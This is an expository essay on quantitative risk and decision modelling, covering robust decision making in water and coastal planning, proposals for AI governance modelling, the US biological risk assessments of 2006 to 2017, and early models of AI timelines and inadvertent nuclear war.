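The book's influence on debate is easier to document than its influence on policy. In February 1972 Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the European Commission, read a preliminary version and wrote to the Commission's president proposing that Europe stop pursuing growth in national product. Mansholt became president a few weeks later, but the Commission did not adopt his programme. In 1977 President Carter ordered a US government study of population, resources and the environment, which compared several world models, including World3. Carter's successor rejected the study's outlook. No law or budget seems to have depended on a World3 run. The team's recommendations required most of the world to change course, and the team had no decision-maker in mind who could have carried them out.

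### Running thousands of futures

In 1993, Steven Bankes, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, proposed a different use for such models. Modellers usually combine what they know into one model and treat it as a substitute for the real system. When they do not know enough to do that, Bankes suggested, they can run the model many times under different assumptions and look for conclusions that hold across the runs. He called this exploratory modelling.

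With his RAND colleagues Robert Lempert and Steven Popper, Bankes developed the idea into robust decision making, a method for finding policies that do acceptably well whichever assumptions turn out to be right. In their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, they returned to the question behind *The Limits to Growth*, using a much smaller simulation of population, economy and environment in rich and poor regions. Weak environmental targets did badly in some futures, and strict ones cost too much in others. A policy that set a near-term target and relaxed it if the cost rose too high did better across the range of futures.

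Analysts begin by listing four things with the people affected: the actions available, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures of success. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this step on the "lake problem", a standard test case in which a town must decide how much pollution to release into a lake each year. In a common version, with random inflows left out, the pollution X in the lake next year is

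X + a + X²/(1 + X²) − bX,

where a is the town's emissions, b is the share of the pollution that the lake clears in a year, and the fraction represents pollution that returns from the sediment. The town chooses a but does not know b. It wants both the economic benefits of polluting and a clean lake.

Analysts then run a proposed policy through many values of the uncertain inputs. Suppose the town plans to release 0.04 units every year, starting with a clean lake. If the lake clears 42% of its pollution annually, the water stays fairly clean. If it clears only 30%, pollution eventually rises until the sediment returns more than the lake can remove, and the lake then stays polluted even if the town stops. The threshold between these outcomes is about 39%. Finding it is more useful than calculating an average result, because the town learns that it should measure how fast the lake clears pollution.

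The last step is to revise the policy. The town could keep releasing 0.04 units a year but stop for good once X reaches 0.25. This saves a lake that clears 30% a year but comes too late for one that clears 20%, so the town might choose an earlier trigger and run the test again.

Real studies vary many inputs together, so analysts use a search algorithm to find the combinations in which a plan most often fails. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal for applying these methods to AI governance, mentions a common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method. The method trims the range of one input after another until the plan fails in most of the remaining runs. The result might be a rule such as "rainfall falls by more than a tenth and imports fall by more than a fifth".

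A set of runs like this shows only in which futures a plan fails. It looks like a Monte Carlo simulation, but analysts do not claim that the futures are equally likely, so failure in 30% of the runs does not mean a 30% chance of failure. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) contrast this approach with the usual practice of using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future.

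### Choosing by regret

Once they have the results, many analysts use regret to compare policies without probabilities. Suppose an authority faces a threat that may turn out to be absent, moderate or severe. The authority can act early, wait, or make a small start that it can expand later. The table gives the total cost of each choice, including damage, with the regret in brackets.

| | Absent | Moderate | Severe | Largest regret |
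|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 40 (40) | 40 (0) | 50 (0) | 40 |
| Wait | 0 (0) | 60 (20) | 120 (70) | 70 |
| Small start | 15 (15) | 45 (5) | 70 (20) | 20 |

If the threat is absent, waiting is best and costs nothing, so acting early has a regret of 40. If the threat is severe, acting early is best and costs 50, and waiting has a regret of 70. The small start is never the cheapest choice, but its regret is never more than 20, so an authority that minimises its largest regret will choose it. An authority that minimises its worst possible cost will act early, because that never costs more than 50.

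### Water and coastal planning

Some of the first practical uses were in water management. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which served about 800,000 people in southern California, had prepared a long-term plan without much attention to climate change. RAND tested the plan in hundreds of futures. It failed most often when three things happened together: the region became drier, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the aquifer. Adding more efficiency measures immediately, and expanding local supplies later if monitoring showed a need, removed most of the failures. The analysis produced a specific change to the plan, although the agency already had reasons to save water.

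The US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River used the method on a larger scale in a study published in 2012. The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how managers would operate the reservoirs, to make 23,508 futures. They counted a future as a failure for the lower basin if, among other things, Lake Mead's surface fell below 1,000 feet. The lake was in danger when the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and included an eight-year drought that averaged less than 13 million. They then tested four portfolios of new supplies and conservation. In most futures, the options needed early included conservation by cities and farms.

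That warning has held up. The river's flow since 2000 has averaged about 12.4 million acre-feet a year, and in July 2022 the lake fell to about 1,040 feet. But much of the drought had already happened by the time of the analysis, so the warning was more a diagnosis than a long-range prediction. The study did not recommend a portfolio. The Bureau and the states followed it with working groups on conservation, and the Bureau later built a public tool on the same principles for the parties negotiating replacements for the operating rules that expire in 2026. The method became part of how the parties discuss the river, but no published evidence shows that it led them to accept a particular cut.

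Louisiana provides stronger evidence that modeling changed a decision. The state's 2007 coastal plan set out a general vision with no fixed budget or ranking of projects. For the next plan, RAND built a flood-risk model and a planning tool that compared nearly 400 projects under different assumptions about sea-level rise, sinking land and storms. Officials used the tool to see what they would gain and lose by spending more on levees or on rebuilding wetlands. The 2012 plan included 109 projects costing $50 billion over 50 years, divided about evenly between flood protection and restoration, and the state legislature approved it unanimously.

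The planners used a few environmental scenarios, not thousands, so the case supports quantitative planning in general more than exploratory modelling. The state began building one of the plan's most prominent projects, a diversion of Mississippi sediment into the Barataria Basin, in 2023 but cancelled it in 2025, after the estimated cost had reached about $3 billion and fishing communities had opposed it.

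### Who chooses the futures

Critics object that analysts who refuse to assign probabilities still do so when they choose which futures to include. Suppose someone adds a fourth future to the table, in which acting early costs 60, waiting costs 300 and the small start costs 150. The largest regret for the small start becomes 90, so the authority should act early instead. The person who added the future has changed the recommendation without having to defend any claim about how likely it is.

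The recommendation also depends on which options are listed, as the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. An emergency measure that costs 100, 100 and 10 in the three original futures would have a largest regret of 100, so nobody would choose it. But adding it to the list lowers the best available cost in the severe future from 50 to 10, which raises the small start's largest regret to 60. Acting early still has a largest regret of 40, so it becomes the recommended choice.

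Max Reddel, who has promoted these methods for AI policy, agreed in a discussion of his *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* that the charge of arbitrariness about futures was justified. But he replied that the field has methods for selecting relevant scenarios and that using them is still better than the default.

A better reply is that analysts can bring in probabilities at the end, when they know which ones matter. In the original table, if the moderate and severe futures are equally likely, the small start has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance that the threat is absent is between 33% and 68%. Officials who disagree about the exact figure may still agree that it lies in that range. Lempert and colleagues used this approach to study whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen its facilities against extreme sea-level rise. They worked out the conditions in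 which the investment would pay, then asked whether the science made those conditions likely enough. They also did a full probabilistic analysis, which led to similar recommendations. This suggests that the method mainly improves how people argue about a decision and doesn't necessarily change what they decide.

A statistical argument also supports robust policies. A policy optimised for one simplified model is fitted to that model's mistakes as well as its correct features. A policy that does tolerably well across many models depends less on the mistakes of any one of them.

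None of this helps much when one of the futures includes human extinction. If the table treats extinction as a far larger loss than everything else, the option with the smallest maximum regret is whichever does best in that future, however implausible that future is. The authority then has to judge how likely that future is, which it was trying to avoid.

### Proposals for AI policy

AI policy is a clear case of deep uncertainty. *Rebooting AI Governance* (Reddel, 2023) proposed simulating AI companies, regulators and the public, each following its own rules of behaviour. The uncertain inputs would include the speed of a sudden gain in AI capabilities, the number of secret laboratories and the computing power needed for human-level AI. The possible actions would include licences for developers, audits and monitoring of the chip supply. A search algorithm would look for combinations of policies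 for which any improvement on one measure would worsen another, and analysts would then test these combinations in tens of thousands of futures.

Reddel wanted to keep measures such as safety, fairness and the cost of compliance separate instead of combining them into a single probability of catastrophe. The MTAIR project, by contrast, planned to calculate such probabilities from a map of the arguments about AI risk. Reddel had not built the simulation, and when a reader asked what it would imply for priorities, he said it was hard to tell before running it. He knew of no earlier attempt to apply the framework to AI governance.

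*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, which cites work from 2026, reports that its author still knew of nobody doing such modeling for AI governance. It proposes a consultancy or a free software model to help policy institutes prepare for sudden events. In one example, China blockades Taiwan. The best response depends on whether the chip factories survive, how many chips the US has stockpiled, whether the Dutch government will restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and which country is ahead in AI. A few handwritten scenarios cannot cover all the combinations. The author also worries that institutes using the same base model would make the same mistakes, whereas now their different plans offer some protection.

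RAND, where the method began, works on both deep uncertainty and AI but has mostly kept the two apart. Its Pardee Center for Longer Range Global Policy and the Future Human Condition, which develops these methods, lists its areas of work as climate change, public participation and policy analysis for complex systems. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that analysis based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when both experts and officials are sure to be surprised. That argument could easily apply to AI, but his summary of the paper does not mention AI.

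Some recent studies of AI risk come closer to the method by using break-even analysis, which finds how large a risk would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. A RAND report of October 2025 examines what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. A study summarised by the discussion site Society Speaks (2026) applies the same approach to a large national investment in research on trustworthy AI, under various assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) uses four scenarios to explore how different costs from AI accidents would affect a country's net benefits. Jackson concludes that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive lead. These studies vary their assumptions without settling on one forecast, but they do not search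 thousands of futures for the conditions in which a policy fails.

Other RAND teams have relied on people instead of simulations. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used a Delphi study of 24 US experts to identify promising policies. Rich Girven describes 52 sessions of a crisis game in which officials, researchers and industry leaders worked through one of nine scenarios involving human-level AI. Such games can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, which a simulation would probably miss, but 52 two-hour sessions cannot test a policy against many futures.

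By October 2026, no published study had used robust decision making to test AI policies across a large set of simulated futures, and nobody had tied a decision by a government or an AI company to such an analysis. Writers have reached similar recommendations by argument alone. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends that governments make resilience the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree so strongly about the future. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends policies that would increase safety without much harm to innovation. A simulation might still show in which futures a policy that seems to meet that standard would fail.

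The main difficulty is probably specifying the relationships in the model. Hydrologists can disagree about future rainfall and still agree on how a reservoir fills. Nobody has an equally reliable account of how AI companies respond to regulation, or of how a system's capabilities affect its chance of escaping control. The list of actions and outcomes may also be incomplete, and running a model more times cannot reveal a kind of event that it omits. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) argues that public decisions about using AI can involve options and consequences that nobody has identified, and that even the boundary of the decision can be unclear.

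Language models may make such simulations easier to build. Pei and colleagues used ChatGPT to turn ordinary-language descriptions of the lake problem and an electricity market into working code, and got acceptable results after a few rounds of human correction. But the lake problem has a public standard implementation to check the code against, and AI governance has no equivalent. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, warns that organisations are turning to language models for difficult decisions with little evidence that the models reason well under uncertainty, and that errors are hard to notice because the problems are so difficult.

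An adaptive policy also needs signposts, meaning observable changes that show when to switch plans. Lake Mead's level is public and usually falls slowly enough to leave time for a response. But *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* points out that governments and companies may keep the most important facts about AI secret for as long as they can. A signpost might then become visible only when it is time to act, so the authority would have to prepare in advance, including for many events that never happen.

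## Two biological risk models commissioned by the US government, 2006 to 2017

After anthrax letters sent to news organisations and senators killed five people in 2001, the US government had to decide which biological weapons to prepare for first. It chose to build a full probabilistic model, although it had very few attacks to learn from and no agreed account of what terrorists would do next. A presidential directive of April 2004 told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, so that officials could set priorities for research, planning and preparedness. Battelle, a research contractor, completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment for DHS in 2006.

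### An event tree with 17 stages

DHS took the method from reactor safety and credited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of five plants as one of its sources. The best public account of the model is a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*. The event tree started with how often a group would attempt an attack, continued through its choice of target and agent (the pathogen or toxin), its preparations, and several points at which the authorities might stop it, and ended with detection. The first three stages, with four attack frequencies, eight kinds of target and 28 agents, produced 896 combinations, and the full tree had about a billion possible paths. Many paths ended early because the attackers failed or the authorities caught them, but the largest tree for a single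 agent contained 192,928 scenarios.

Experts gave a range of probabilities for every branch, including the branches where the attackers made a choice. A computer drew from these ranges to make 500 versions of each agent's tree. Separate models estimated the deaths at the end of each path. A typical scenario might have a probability of 1 in 10 billion, given that the attackers used that agent, and kill tens of thousands of people. If it killed 50,000, it would add 0.000005 expected deaths to the agent's total. DHS added up the expected deaths from each agent's scenarios, weighted the total by the chance that attackers would choose that agent, and ranked all 28 agents.

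DHS then divided every result by the total risk and published only the resulting shares, not the total. The reviewers pointed out that if better alarms and quarantine cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, no figure in the ranking would change. DHS (2008) replied that its customers in the White House had asked for relative risk and that it could remove the division at the "push of a button". Officials could use the ranking to choose which agent to study first, but not to judge whether a defence against all 28 was worth its cost.

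### The 2008 review

DHS had asked the National Research Council, then the working arm of the National Academies, to check its methods. In its final report, the council's committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults in it.

One error the committee found was in a formula for the number of attacks a group would carry out after a first success. If each further attack succeeds with probability p and the group stops at its first failure, the expected total is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p is 0.9. The formula in the DHS report gave 1.25, and Battelle's attempt at a correction gave 91. DHS admitted the mistake but argued that it had not affected the ranking, because it changed the frequency of attacks and canceled out when DHS divided by the total, a step the committee disliked.

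The committee also thought the model far too complicated. It pointed out that calculating expected deaths didn't require ranges for the probabilities, since a probability equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 gives the same result as a probability of 0.2. Along a chain of events, this holds only if the errors in the different probabilities are independent. DHS answered that without the ranges, officials would have treated the order of the 28 agents as more certain than it was. That is a good reason to keep the ranges, but it doesn't justify dividing the model into 17 stages.

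Officials might have learned more from simpler graphs. The reviewers noted that three agents accounted for about 80% of the probability of selection, and wanted DHS to show this beside the results. Readers could then have seen how much the ranking depended on the experts' opinions about what terrorists would choose.

The committee also said that the disease models were too detailed for the available data. DHS complained that the committee had examined a model proposed for the 2008 assessment, and said that the 2006 version had used that type of model for only six contagious agents.

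### An adversary who responds to defences

The most important objection was that a terrorist who sees that one target is well protected may attack another, whereas an engineer who strengthens one valve does not make a different valve fail more often. Norman Rasmussen had given a similar warning in 1976, a year after his reactor study. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), he said that the study had assumed basically random failures, and that this assumption was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

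In an invented example, an attacker can use route A or route B. Experts give A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the government can either spend its whole budget defending against A or divide it between the two.

| Defence | Damage by route A | Damage by route B | Expected damage at fixed probabilities | Damage if the attacker picks the worse route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
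| All on A | 20 | 90 | 34 | 90 |
| Divided | 60 | 55 | 59 | 60 |

If the probabilities are fixed, the government should spend everything on A. But if the attacker can see the defences and choose the more damaging route, spending everything on A would reduce the damage only from 100 to 90, and the government should divide the budget. Assuming fixed probabilities therefore leads to the wrong decision even if the experts were right about what the attacker would have done before the government acted.

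In another chapter of its 2008 review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management*, the National Academies committee proposed several remedies. The simplest was red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and look for weaknesses. This is cheap and can expose things planners have overlooked, but it does not show how to divide a budget.

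The committee also suggested turning the event tree into a decision tree from the attackers' point of view. Where the 2006 model assigned a probability to an attacker's decision, the new model would select the option with the greatest expected damage. Detection, interception and technical failure would still have probabilities.

A third proposal had three steps. The government chooses a set of defences d, the attacker observes them and chooses an attack a, and the government then responds with whatever measures m its earlier spending allows. The best defence is the solution to

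min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)].

The model would calculate the attacker's best choice, or best mixture of choices, so analysts would not have to ask experts how likely each attack was. A related game-theory method draws the possible losses at random many times and counts how often each decision is best, so that analysts do not overlook a threat nearly as serious as the worst one.

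In the commentary *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 would have been dismissed under the model, because multiplying a series of small probabilities would have produced a very small risk. This objection is less convincing than the one about changing targets. A rare event should have a small probability, and multiplying by the number of deaths is the correct way to calculate an expected loss. The danger is that experts will set the probabilities too low, or leave them unchanged when the defences change.

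### The department's reply

DHS said that the committee's models assumed attackers always knew which choice would do the most harm. It argued that terrorists were unlikely to know this, because the US government could not always predict it even after a decade of developing consequence models. DHS added that the damage attackers expected was what mattered, and that nobody had data on it. The committee accepted that its approach was conservative and thought that a defender should plan that way.

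In the example, the choice depends on how likely the attacker is to notice the defences and switch to the worse route. If the attacker otherwise follows the experts' original probabilities, dividing the budget is better when the chance of switching is above about 45%. DHS and the committee were in effect disagreeing about a probability like this, which neither had estimated. The same difficulty affects later estimates of how much language models could help people who want to cause a pandemic.

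DHS also argued that its intelligence analysts had considered the terrorists' aims and the likely consequences when they supplied the probabilities. Those probabilities may well have been reasonable for attacks against the defences of 2006. But officials were using the assessment to choose new defences, so they needed to know how the attackers' choices would change in response. An event tree can include such changes if experts give separate probabilities for each defence under consideration, but the 2006 model did not do this.

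DHS argued that the committee had gone too far in rejecting the whole assessment, because a poll of risk analysts and a literature review showed that specialists disagreed about whether event trees suited terrorism. It added that a simpler scoring exercise had confirmed 75% to 80% of the model's priorities. This shows that the ranking did not depend on the details of the tree, though both methods could rest on the same mistaken beliefs about terrorists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an outside critic, called the work a significant computational advance but argued that the intentions and abilities of actual adversaries mattered more than the technology.

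DHS added wider economic and agricultural losses to the 2008 assessment and planned to explore other models from the 2009 financial year. Parnell and colleagues thought none of the changes in the 2008 version answered the committee's main criticisms.

### Few documented uses

The assessment was produced for the White House homeland security staff and had a general purpose. It ranked biological agents but did not start from a list of possible defences and their costs, as a decision analyst would have done, and officials had to work out for themselves how to use the ranking.

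The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later checked whether they had done so. Its findings cover more than 20 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear assessments, on which DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004, so they do not show how the biological model alone was used. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reported that planners had used the assessments directly in two of 12 emergency response plans, because they thought the figures were better than their earlier assumptions. DHS officials said seven more plans had used the assessments as background, but the officials had no documents showing this. The remaining three plans did not use the assessments, and the officials for two of those plans had never heard of them.

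GAO also examined seven of the department's capabilities for detecting or responding to attacks. DHS had used the biological assessment to check that BioWatch, its network of air samplers, could generally detect the agents that posed the greatest risk. This was sensible, but it did not change the programme. GAO recommended written rules on when officials should consult the assessments. DHS agreed, then put the work on hold indefinitely while it developed a tool to estimate how much risk each of 102 programmes could remove. By 2016 the department was starting to build the link between risks and spending that the 2008 committee had said was missing.

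The strongest evidence that the assessment influenced decisions concerns research. GAO reported in 2017 that the department's biodefence laboratory had based its threat research programme primarily on the assessment's results and the gaps in knowledge it revealed. The model helped officials choose what to study, and that research could be useful even if the model's probabilities of attack were poor. The model also supplied new planning figures for the two response plans, but GAO's summary does not show which preparations changed as a result, and no one can tell whether the model made the country safer.

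### The laboratory accidents of 2014

The other government-funded model covered risks that researchers themselves might create. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and scientists argued for years about whether such gain-of-function experiments were worth the risk. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for some of this research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

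By then, critics of the research had published estimates of the risk of laboratory accidents. In 2012, Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester put the chance of an escape at 0.3% per laboratory per year. For 42 laboratories, that implied an 80% chance of at least one escape in about 13 years. In May 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani used US accident records to estimate that ten laboratories working for ten years would have nearly a 20% chance of infecting at least one worker. Neither figure is the probability of a pandemic, because most infected workers might not start one.

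These estimates supported the campaign for a pause, but the White House announcement cited recent accidents at federal facilities. That summer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had potentially exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In July, a group of scientists including Lipsitch had mentioned such accidents when they called for a halt until there was a quantitative and credible assessment of the risks and benefits.

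The best-known estimates of the chance of a pandemic came after the pause. In December 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put it at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied that general accident records were a poor guide to the risk at his own laboratory, which had specialised equipment, vaccinated staff and quarantine plans. His own estimate was so low that the risk would be negligible, and the government had no obvious way to choose between the two estimates.

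### Comparing altered viruses with natural ones

NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to carry out the assessment for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research that could be misused. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study with separate parts on accidents, misuse and benefits.

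Gryphon Scientific's *Risk & Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* assessed accidents quantitatively and drew a good deal on methods from the nuclear industry. Its bibliography includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on fault trees. The analysts traced how spills, equipment failures and human errors might let a virus out, then modelled whether an outbreak would take hold and how many people it would harm. For misuse, they used what Casagrande called a "semi-quantitative" method, because there is no equivalent of an equipment failure rate for thieves or disloyal employees. They described the benefits in words, asking whether each type of experiment could improve vaccines, treatments or disease surveillance, and whether safer methods could do the same.

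Casagrande's team set out to measure how much the risk changed when researchers worked with an altered virus instead of a natural one. Gryphon's final report explained that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict the absolute frequency of infections. A ratio of the two viruses' risks can avoid this problem. Suppose a laboratory's annual chance of infecting a worker is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 for either virus, and that an infected worker starts a pandemic 1% of the time with the natural virus and 5% of the time with the altered one. The altered virus's annual risk could then be anything from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2 million, but it is always five times the natural virus's risk.

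This was enough to identify the experiments that needed the most scrutiny. Gryphon found that many of the alterations it examined raised the risk only a little, while a few raised it greatly. The ratio could not show whether society should accept even the safest of these experiments, because multiplying a risk by five may be acceptable if the risk is tiny but not if it is moderate.

The result also depends on the natural virus chosen for comparison. If a worker infected with the 1918 influenza virus would start a pandemic 10% of the time, the altered virus in the example would appear half as dangerous as the natural one, instead of five times as dangerous. Gryphon's use of the 1918 virus was contentious enough that Casagrande put it on the agenda of a talk at the National Academies in February 2016.

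Critics had little time to examine the work. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, complained that he had less than a month to read about a thousand pages, so he discussed only the chapter on accidents. A more serious problem was that the report gave accident risks in numbers and benefits in words. Nobody could subtract one from the other, so the board had to use its own judgment about whether a possible vaccine justified a given chance of a pandemic.

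### From the analysis to the 2017 policy

The board had a more definite task than the users of the bioterrorism assessment, because the government had stopped paying for certain experiments and needed rules for deciding which to resume. The board had also helped to design the study, through a framework it issued in May 2015. But according to a working paper, NSABB (2015), the members responsible for the recommendations considered existing policy, ethics and the views of interested groups as well as the model.

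The board issued its recommendations in May 2016 and said they were "informed by" the assessments (NSABB, 2016). It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies, those likely to produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight. It recommended that a panel with varied expertise review these studies before the government agreed to fund them. The board's conclusion fits Gryphon's finding that a few alterations accounted for most of the added risk, so the model probably helped the board limit extra oversight to a small set of studies.

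In January 2017, the White House issued guidance based largely on the board's advice. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own review framework that December, and NIH ended the pause the same day. Under the framework, reviewers must decide whether the potential benefits justify the risks and whether a safer method would work as well. The framework sets no limit on the probability of an accident and does not require applicants to calculate that probability.

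The department might have reached a similar policy without Gryphon's analysis. In 2013 it had adopted a review for some H5N1 experiments, in which reviewers already had to ask whether there were safer alternatives and whether researchers could manage the risks. The new framework extended this approach to other potential pandemic viruses. Gryphon's analysis was part of the process and may have affected which experiments fell under the rules. But there is little sign that it determined what reviewers had to ask or persuaded the government to resume funding.

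Experience since then cannot show whether that choice was right. If ten laboratories did the riskiest work for three years, the chance of a pandemic would be between 0.3% and 3% by Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and almost zero by Fouchier's estimate, so the likely result in either case would be no pandemic.

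## The first quantitative models of existential risk, 2008 to 2016

The government sponsored the two biological models because officials had priorities to set or rules to write. Most of the first quantitative models of existential risk had no client, and researchers at small non-profit organisations built them on their own initiative. Those who modelled the risk from advanced AI had no past accidents to count.

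The Uncertain Future, a free web tool for forecasting when AI would reach human level, was one of the earliest quantitative models of existential risk. It came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to notes in the institute's code repository for the tool, the team did most of the work in the summer of 2008 and announced the release in December 2009.

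### A forecast built from the user's own beliefs

The tool's designers thought that writers about the future relied too much on stories. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* that the best-known futurists each concentrated on a single scenario, and that even experts put too much confidence in scenarios they can easily picture. If a story has five independent parts and each is 80% likely, the whole story is 33% likely. The other 67% is the chance of a future the storyteller left out, and the designers worried that policymakers neglected those futures too.

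Users of The Uncertain Future entered a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity. Many found that their own answers implied a probability of less than half for the future they had regarded as the main one. Two users who disagreed about AI could compare answers to see whether they differed about computer chips, neuroscience or the risk of nuclear war. On unfamiliar subjects, users could adopt expert estimates, which the tool displayed beside the questions.

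The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* divided the forecast into four parts. Users first judged whether human-level AI was possible, then estimated how long it would take if nothing unusual happened. They then considered whether a catastrophe might interrupt the research and whether methods of improving human intelligence might speed it up. The simulated future ended with human-level AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070, whichever came first.

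The model included two routes to AI, which were imitating the human brain in software and designing an intelligent program without copying the brain. For the brain route, users estimated how much computing a simulation would need and when Moore's law would end. Moore's law is the tendency for the number of transistors on an affordable chip to double about every two years. If the trend lasts ten years longer than expected, the same money buys 32 times as much computing, so even moderate uncertainty about the end date makes estimates of future computing very uncertain. The designers mostly used log-normal distributions, in which a quantity is as likely to be ten times above its middle value as ten times below it.

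For each year, the tool compared the computing that a dollar would buy with the amount needed. According to *A5 Math*, one of its technical notes, the tool then multiplied the resulting probability by two others to get the chance of brain-based AI. According to another note, *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, it treated the two routes as independent and calculated the chance that at least one would succeed.

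The model's weakest assumption was that the user's uncertainties were independent, as its designers admitted in The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If a simulation has to copy individual neurons, it will need both more hardware and better brain scanners, so a delay in one makes a delay in the other more likely. Suppose a user gives each of the three factors in the brain route a 50% chance by some year. The tool would multiply them to get 12.5%, but if a single fact about the brain decides all three, the right answer is 50%. Rayhawk and colleagues called their design a continuous-time Bayesian network, meaning one whose quantities change over time, but they gave up much of the advantage of such a network by assuming independence.

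The designers argued that people already act on probability judgments without statistics, in reply to critics who thought probabilities were meaningless for technologies that did not exist. A pedestrian, for example, watches for cars but not for falling anvils, despite having no statistics on anvils. The designers also argued that overconfidence was more dangerous than underconfidence. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance and later learns that the chance is one in a million has made no serious mistake, because most 5% possibilities turn out to be false, but someone who has to move from one in a million up to 5% was probably far too sure.

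The tool's forecast depended on each user's answers, so there is no single prediction to check against events. The tool worked for only a short time. In *The Uncertain Future*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one user reported that the boxes kept returning to their old values. Another complained in 2013 that web browsers had practically stopped supporting Java, the software the tool needed.

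### False alarms and nuclear war

Modellers of nuclear war had more evidence, because the US had released some records of its false alarms. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated how likely the US or Russia was to launch missiles in the mistaken belief that the other had attacked. They left out deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

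The US warning system responds to a possible attack in stages. When one type of sensor, such as a satellite, detects an apparent launch, operators hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate. If a second type, such as radar, seems to confirm it, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If the evidence still looks convincing, the president joins a Missile Attack Conference and must decide whether to launch before the incoming warheads can disrupt a response.

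Between 1977 and 1983, the US held 43 to 255 display conferences a year and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. The paper identified no US false alarm that had reached the president. A Russian false alarm did reach the president in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket resembled a submarine-launched missile and Russian leaders considered a nuclear response.

The top of the fault tree is an OR gate that joins mistaken launches in calm periods to mistaken launches during a US-Russian crisis. Below it, AND gates require a false alarm, its promotion to a Missile Attack Conference and a decision to launch. Under the model's assumptions, a single alarm that operators failed to explain in time might be enough to bring in the president during a crisis. The tree also includes nuclear terrorism that either country might mistake for an attack by the other.

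In the model, false alarms occur at random at a constant average rate. If alarms of type i occur xᵢ times a year, and the conditions for war after each one have probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on, the rate of inadvertent war is

x = Σ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …),

and the chance of at least one such war in a year is 1 − e^(−x). For example, suppose there are two threat assessments a year, one in 20 reaches the president, and one in ten of those leads to a launch. The rate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01, or about a 1% chance of war each year.

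If operators in a crisis take an average of y minutes to explain an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y). With an average of two minutes, 8% of alarms would still be unexplained after five minutes and 0.7% after ten. Leaders may have up to half an hour if a missile seems to come from the other country's territory, and almost no time if it seems to come from a submarine near their coast.

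The hardest probability to estimate was that a leader would decide to launch, which had never happened. For events that had never been recorded, the authors began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated by Bayes' rule. After one case without a launch, this method gives an average probability of one in three that the next case will end in a launch, and after ten such cases it gives one in 12. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption, and the authors called this estimate perhaps the clearest weakness of their approach.

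Their preprint puts the mean annual probability of inadvertent war at about 2% and the median at 0.9%. The 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in a calm period lowers the mean to 1%, the median to 0.3%, and the bottom of the interval to 0.001%. In the model, ordinary false alarms contribute far more to the risk than nuclear terrorism does.

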